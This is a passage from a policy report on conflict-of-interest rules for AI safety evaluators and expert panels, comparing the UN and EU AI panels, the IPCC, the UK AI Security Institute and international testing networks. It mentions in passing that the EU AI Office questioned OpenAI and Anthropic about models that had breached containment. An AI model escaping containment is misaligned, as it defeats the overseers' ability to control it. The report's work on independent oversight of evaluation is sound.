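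None of the recommendations is law yet. The legislature returns on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin notes that an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but would need a two-thirds majority in both houses.

### New York and Congress

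Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. An early draft also required a yearly third-party audit, but lawmakers appear to have removed that requirement before passing the bill in 2025. If so, the act has no auditors whose independence it could regulate. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, so it may need detailed rules on auditors' conflicts of interest sooner than New York.

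The federal FRONTIER Act would put testing requirements into national law, and it has some support from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, backs it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September. The bill's effect on the independence of its licensed private verifiers would depend heavily on what they must do to keep their licences. Congress could copy AB 1405's wording on self-review and job negotiations. California did not enact a limit on income from one client or a cooling-off period after an audit, so Congress would need another model for those rules.

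## International panels and government testing institutes

Most governments outside California and the EU have no rules for evaluators, but many still need to know how dangerous AI models are. They get some of this information from expert panels, which interpret existing evidence, and some from government testing institutes, which examine models themselves or coordinate other testers. Colleagues and readers can check a panel member's slanted conclusion against the same studies and disagree, but if a tester with a conflict of interest stops too early, they have no results from the tests that weren't run.

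### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not test models. Their main task is to write a yearly report that summarises research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, without prescribing policies.

The panel's conflict-of-interest rules are in its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts when nominated, and members must keep disclosing them after appointment. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not join. Donors may support the panel if their contributions are public.

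These rules leave large gaps. The resolution does not specify who should review the disclosures, require anyone to publish them, or provide for recusal. It does not exclude developers' employees, so two people from the same company could serve. It also encourages private companies to contribute, so a developer could openly help fund a panel that assesses the risks of its products. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's impartiality rests on members' duty to disclose and on their serving in a personal capacity. The panel could fill most of these gaps with its own procedures.

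Governments can also put pressure on the panel. More than 2,600 people applied, and three UN bodies reviewed the candidates before the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them. When the Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Trump administration objected to "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen, the Inquirer reports. Published declarations of interest would have given the argument a factual basis, though they would not have satisfied every government.

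### Criticism of the panel's first report

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the report names the panel's donors but gives no amounts or conditions. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. Readers cannot tell whether the fund paid for a few plane tickets or for most of the support staff. The report also contains no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues do not treat any of this as evidence that donors or companies control the panel.

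The criticism of the panel's evidence may be more serious. The panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but its own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. No rule about members' shareholdings would fix this. Beside each important finding, the panel could state who ran the test, who paid for it and whether the developer could veto publication.

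Tucker and colleagues also think the report's emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some prominent members. One of the panel's two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is also co-president of the nonprofit LawZero. In October he was among about 400 scientists who called for an international body to oversee containment standards for advanced AI, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A strong opinion is not in itself a conflict of interest, and it would be odd to exclude scientists for having one. The better remedy is to appoint people who disagree and to publish their disagreements, as Tucker and colleagues recommend. Bengio's position at LawZero, however, is the kind of professional interest that members should declare.

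Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish full declarations of interest and set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules. They also want donations pooled, so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work, and the panel separated from its secretariat. The UN's digital technology office, which coordinates the secretariat, also helped review the candidates and has its own policy goals. The UN replies that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. That is a useful protection, but a secretariat can still influence a report through the drafts and background papers it prepares.

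Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, a role disclosed in the article. This probably gives her more reason to want the panel to succeed than to attack it.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has stricter rules for the 60 experts who advise the AI Office under the AI Act. The Commission appointed them in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that they have already contributed to enforcement by supplying questions for the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. A member with a stake in either company could have tried to steer those questions away from that company or towards its rival.

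The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* bars panel members from working for any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and from having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Because the ban applies to every provider, it covers ties to a developer's competitors, which AEF-1 and the EU's Code of Practice largely leave out. Members must declare their own interests and relevant circumstances of close relatives, and update the declaration whenever something changes. The panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

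The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) includes a form on which applicants must list jobs, consulting, unpaid posts, advisory roles and research support from the past five years, including support for their research organisation. They must also list any current investment in one company that is worth more than €10,000 or carries at least 5 percent of the votes. Someone with €9,000 in each of five developers would have €45,000 at stake but could answer "no" to the investment question. A final question about anything else that could seem to undermine independence might cover these holdings, but adding them together would be simpler.

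The form defines close relatives as spouses, children and parents, which excludes siblings. Bak-Coleman's hypothetical evaluator, whose sister ran the company he was assessing, would therefore have to report her interests under the final question too.

Commission staff decide whether an applicant's declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they may reject the applicant, or appoint them but exclude them from drafting certain opinions or from discussing or voting on certain items. A former OpenAI employee could therefore work on biological risks in general but be excluded from an inquiry into OpenAI.

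The regulation also partly addresses self-review. The Commission may hire a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf, but it must consider whether that job would compromise any task the member is already doing for the panel. If it would, the Commission must give that task to someone else.

The panel depends much more on the Commission than on developers. The Commission appoints the members, gives them tasks and pays them for work that the AI Office requests, and the Office helps to run the secretariat that manages conflicts of interest. Members might hesitate to embarrass the Office, but they can decide for themselves to prepare a formal alert about a dangerous model. Issuing an alert takes a majority of the members, so one member with a conflict could not do it alone.

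According to The Brussels Times, the Commission also appointed a separate Advisory Forum with members from industry, universities and civil society. There, companies can explain how a rule would work in practice without helping to write the expert panel's opinions. MLCommons could make the same separation for AILuminate, whose working group includes developers' employees.

### How the climate panel handles a conflict

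The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. It was founded in 1988 but had no conflict-of-interest policy until 2011, so the UN's AI panel is not unusually slow. The current policy, from the IPCC (2024), covers its leaders, the main authors and review editors of its reports, and professional staff in its technical units. It works as follows:

1. Before appointment, the person fills in a confidential form. The questions cover jobs, consulting, research support, investments, patents, expert testimony, unpaid positions and who pays for travel. One question covers the interests of siblings, adult children and close colleagues.
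2. For authors, the elected leaders of the relevant working group review the form before the work starts. For candidates for the IPCC's leadership, a conflicts committee does so. The committee consists of the elected members of the executive committee and two legal experts from UN agencies.
3. If the reviewers find a conflict, they discuss solutions with the person, who might sell an investment, give up a post or stay out of the affected discussions and decisions.
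4. If nothing resolves the conflict, a candidate for the leadership cannot stand for election, and an author normally cannot take part.
5. In exceptional cases, the committee may keep an author whose contribution is unique if it can prevent the conflict from harming the report. It must then publicly disclose the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author.

People must report changes every year. Authors can ask the conflicts committee to reconsider a decision by the working group's leaders, but the decision stands in the meantime.

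The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy defines a conflict of interest as the chance of a direct and material gain from a report's conclusions. It treats strong opinions as bias, which the IPCC manages by choosing authors with different views. This distinction would help the UN's AI panel respond to criticism of its members' research agendas. It works less well for a team of three testers, which is too small to balance many opinions.

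The policy covers only current interests. A pending job application counts, but the possibility of applying one day does not. METR's evaluator would probably have had to report the talks with Anthropic under this rule. A job that ended last month is harder to classify. The policy excludes past interests that "cannot reasonably affect current behavior", so a recent one might still count. The EU's five-year question is much clearer on this point.

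The main weakness of the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy is that the panel's own leaders apply it in private. Most members of the conflicts committee belong to the group whose forms it judges. Under the committee's methods of work (IPCC, 2018), members must at least recuse themselves from cases involving them or their close associates, and from appeals against decisions by a group they belong to.

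The IPCC (2018) reports that some committee members were concerned about how little information the early forms contained. The committee's chair was to ask the 13 elected members of the executive committee for more detail. In March 2013 the committee reviewed all 45 forms from the IPCC's leaders and found no conflicts, though it asked one person for more information. The IPCC may have chosen its leaders carefully, or the forms may still have been too vague. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the forms are confidential and the IPCC destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends.

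| | UN AI panel | EU AI panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of affected companies | Not excluded | Excluded if the company provides AI | Allowed if any conflict can be resolved |
| Look-back period | None stated | Five years for most ties | Current interests only |
| Who reviews declarations | Not specified | Commission staff | Working group leaders or the conflicts committee |
| Published declarations | Not required | Yes | No, except for a conflict the committee tolerates |
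| Remedies | None specified | Rejection, limits on tasks or votes, dismissal | Giving up the interest, recusal, exclusion |

Suppose the researcher from Larkfield, the invented host, applied to all three. She left Corvane two years ago and still owns €50,000 of its shares. She would have to disclose the shares to the UN, but the resolution has no rule for what would happen next. If the Commission appointed her, it would publish both the job and the shares, and could exclude her from any work involving Corvane. Under a policy like the IPCC's, the old job would probably not matter, but she would have to sell the shares or recuse herself. If she could not sell them and the report covered the whole AI industry, recusal might leave her with almost nothing to do. The reviewers would then have to reject her or explain publicly why they needed her.

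### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, needs no fees from developers, but it still has conflicts of interest involving access, staff and the government's own aims.

The institute's early access to models depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and in 2026 the US government showed that it could also cut off that access. CNA reports that on October 11 the Trump administration lifted a block on American labs giving the institute models for safety testing. The institute therefore needs the goodwill of both the companies and a foreign government that may dislike unfavourable findings about American products.

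This pressure does not prove that the institute has softened any findings. The institute could make the pressure more visible by publishing a register of the models it asked to test, the access it received, and when that access began and ended. A developer or government that withdrew access after a critical report would then have to explain the timing.

The institute has also recruited staff from AI developers. Geoffrey Irving, who became its research director in 2024, came from Google DeepMind and had previously worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had also worked at OpenAI. The institute would be much weaker without people like them, but they can have the same personal conflicts of interest as former developer employees who work for other evaluators.

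British civil servants normally have to declare relevant outside interests, and some need permission to take a related job after leaving, which can come with a waiting period. These rules would suit model testers, because a tester can affect a developer's interests as much as many officials who award contracts can. The institute could also publish how many of its testers worked for a developer in the past five years and how often it recused someone. Readers would then learn whether it applies the rules without seeing junior staff's finances.

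Britain also wants to attract the companies whose models it tests. In July 2025 the technology department, which ran the institute, signed an agreement with OpenAI to explore using its technology in public services and investing in British data centres. The agreement also covered cooperation with the institute. If testers found a serious fault shortly before a public service adopted an OpenAI model, ministers would have a reason to prefer a quiet repair to a public warning. The Davis-Besse nuclear case shows that an agency can protect a company's interests even when its inspectors take no money from the company.

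Under the IPCC's policy, people who write its reports should avoid also approving the text on behalf of a government. A similar rule would help at government testing institutes, where officials who negotiate deals with a developer should have no say in the institute's findings about that developer. The head of the institute could also have the right to publish a finding, or report it confidentially to a parliamentary committee, without a minister's approval.

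### What the international Network recommends

Governments coordinate some of their testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the UK institute. The Network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its original mission statement, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, emphasised a common technical understanding of safety risks, though it also mentioned expanding access to AI's benefits. The Network now concentrates on the science of measurement. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes outside evaluators as important for "promoting trusted adoption of AI".

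Accurate testing helps people decide which systems to adopt, but an evaluator whose goal is to build trust may come to see an alarming result as a failure. "Informed decisions about adoption" would be a better goal, because it allows for a decision not to adopt.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul alongside industry leaders and civil society organisations. The document gives outside evaluators detailed advice on choosing tests, getting models to perform well, writing code and finding errors. It has no section on independence, funding or conflicts of interest. It also does not cover how to interpret results, the stage at which an evaluator decides whether to call a danger "limited" or "concerning".

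Some of its technical advice would still make bias easier to detect. Evaluators should adjust their methods on one set of questions and use a separate set, typically 20 to 30 percent of the total, for the final score. They should also keep full logs and record the settings they tried and abandoned. A second evaluator could use these records to see whether the first gave up too soon.

The Network tells evaluators to consider business objectives, particularly when they work for private firms, but this advice needs more care when the client is a developer. It makes sense in the Network's example, where a company buying hiring software may care more about finding every strong candidate than about filtering out weak ones. A developer paying for a safety test, however, wants to release its model, and the document does not distinguish between these situations.

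It also recommends checking early results against scores from developers or other published tests and investigating large differences, which can reveal a faulty set-up. But an evaluator who looks for mistakes only after disagreeing with the developer will tend to end up closer to the developer's figures. Evaluators should look just as hard for mistakes when the scores agree.

Canada's institute partly fills the gap on conflicts of interest in a companion post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The post includes potential conflicts among the five things that every evaluator should report, and says evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer or with the organisation using the model. Readers can then decide whether they need another independent test. The post does not list particular ties or set a look-back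 period, so it leaves evaluators even more discretion than AEF-1 does.

The same post suggests that the Network's institutes are well placed to hold secret test questions. As benchmark hosts, they could avoid Epoch's problem with FrontierMath by refusing to let any developer own the questions. But a government with a national AI company to promote would have its own reason to leak the questions. Several countries could each write and keep part of the test so that no government had all of it.

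### Joint calls for independent evaluation

On September 21, 2026, a group of national leaders called for companies to adopt mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Signatories from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission supported the statement at launch. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later, and the statement stayed open for others to join.

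The initial signatories did not include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Half of the Network's ten members were therefore missing, including the US and UK. The statement does not define independence or specify who should choose and pay evaluators.

Britain, France and Japan did sign a later text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on November 9. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They endorsed "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but developers promised only to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI and Anthropic currently choose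 their own evaluators, and the declaration they signed unsurprisingly leaves that practice in place.

The declaration's most useful promise may be a public repository of non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. If the format included who chose the evaluator, who paid and whether the developer could veto publication, researchers could check whether evaluators with closer ties to developers report fewer problems. They would still need to account for differences in the models and dangers each evaluator tested.

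### Which panel rules suit a testing body

The EU's declaration form could work for a testing body with few changes. A five-year look-back, questions about relatives and limits on particular tasks would cover most of the personal conflicts described in earlier sections. Publishing every declaration is less suitable, because people who test models for weapons risks could become targets for foreign intelligence services or criminals. An institute could publish its leaders' declarations and have someone outside the testing team review the rest.

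The outside reviewer matters because colleagues in an office of 20 will find it awkward to judge one another. Small evaluators could share a conflicts committee, perhaps organised by the AI Evaluator Forum, with members mostly from outside AI. Members would stay out of cases involving their own organisation or close associates, as they do at the IPCC.

The IPCC's exception for people with conflicts of interest who can make a unique contribution would also suit AI safety evaluation, which has few experts. METR already discloses conflicts that it cannot mitigate, but it decides for itself which conflicts those are. Under the IPCC's approach, a committee would have to find that the person was irreplaceable and publish its reasons. Testing bodies should count how often they use the exception, since using it for every evaluation would leave the conflict-of-interest rule with no effect.

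The EU's ban on contracts with AI companies could apply to individual testers but not to the organisation, because the organisation usually needs some agreement with a developer to test an unreleased model. It could instead limit its agreements to access, confidentiality and reasonable payment for the test.

A large panel can dilute one member's conflict of interest more than a small testing team can. One person is less than 2 percent of a 60-member panel but a quarter of a four-person team. Limits on voting, like those in medicine, would therefore be less effective for a testing body. It should check for conflicts before it assigns work, and again whenever a tester starts talking to a developer about a job.

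None of the panels' rules would protect a testing institute from losing access to models, because panels mostly use evidence that others have collected. The AI Office has a legal power to obtain access to a model, and the UK institute would need a similar power to stop relying on developers' consent. Even a British law granting that power might not help much if the US government ordered an American company not to hand over an unreleased model.
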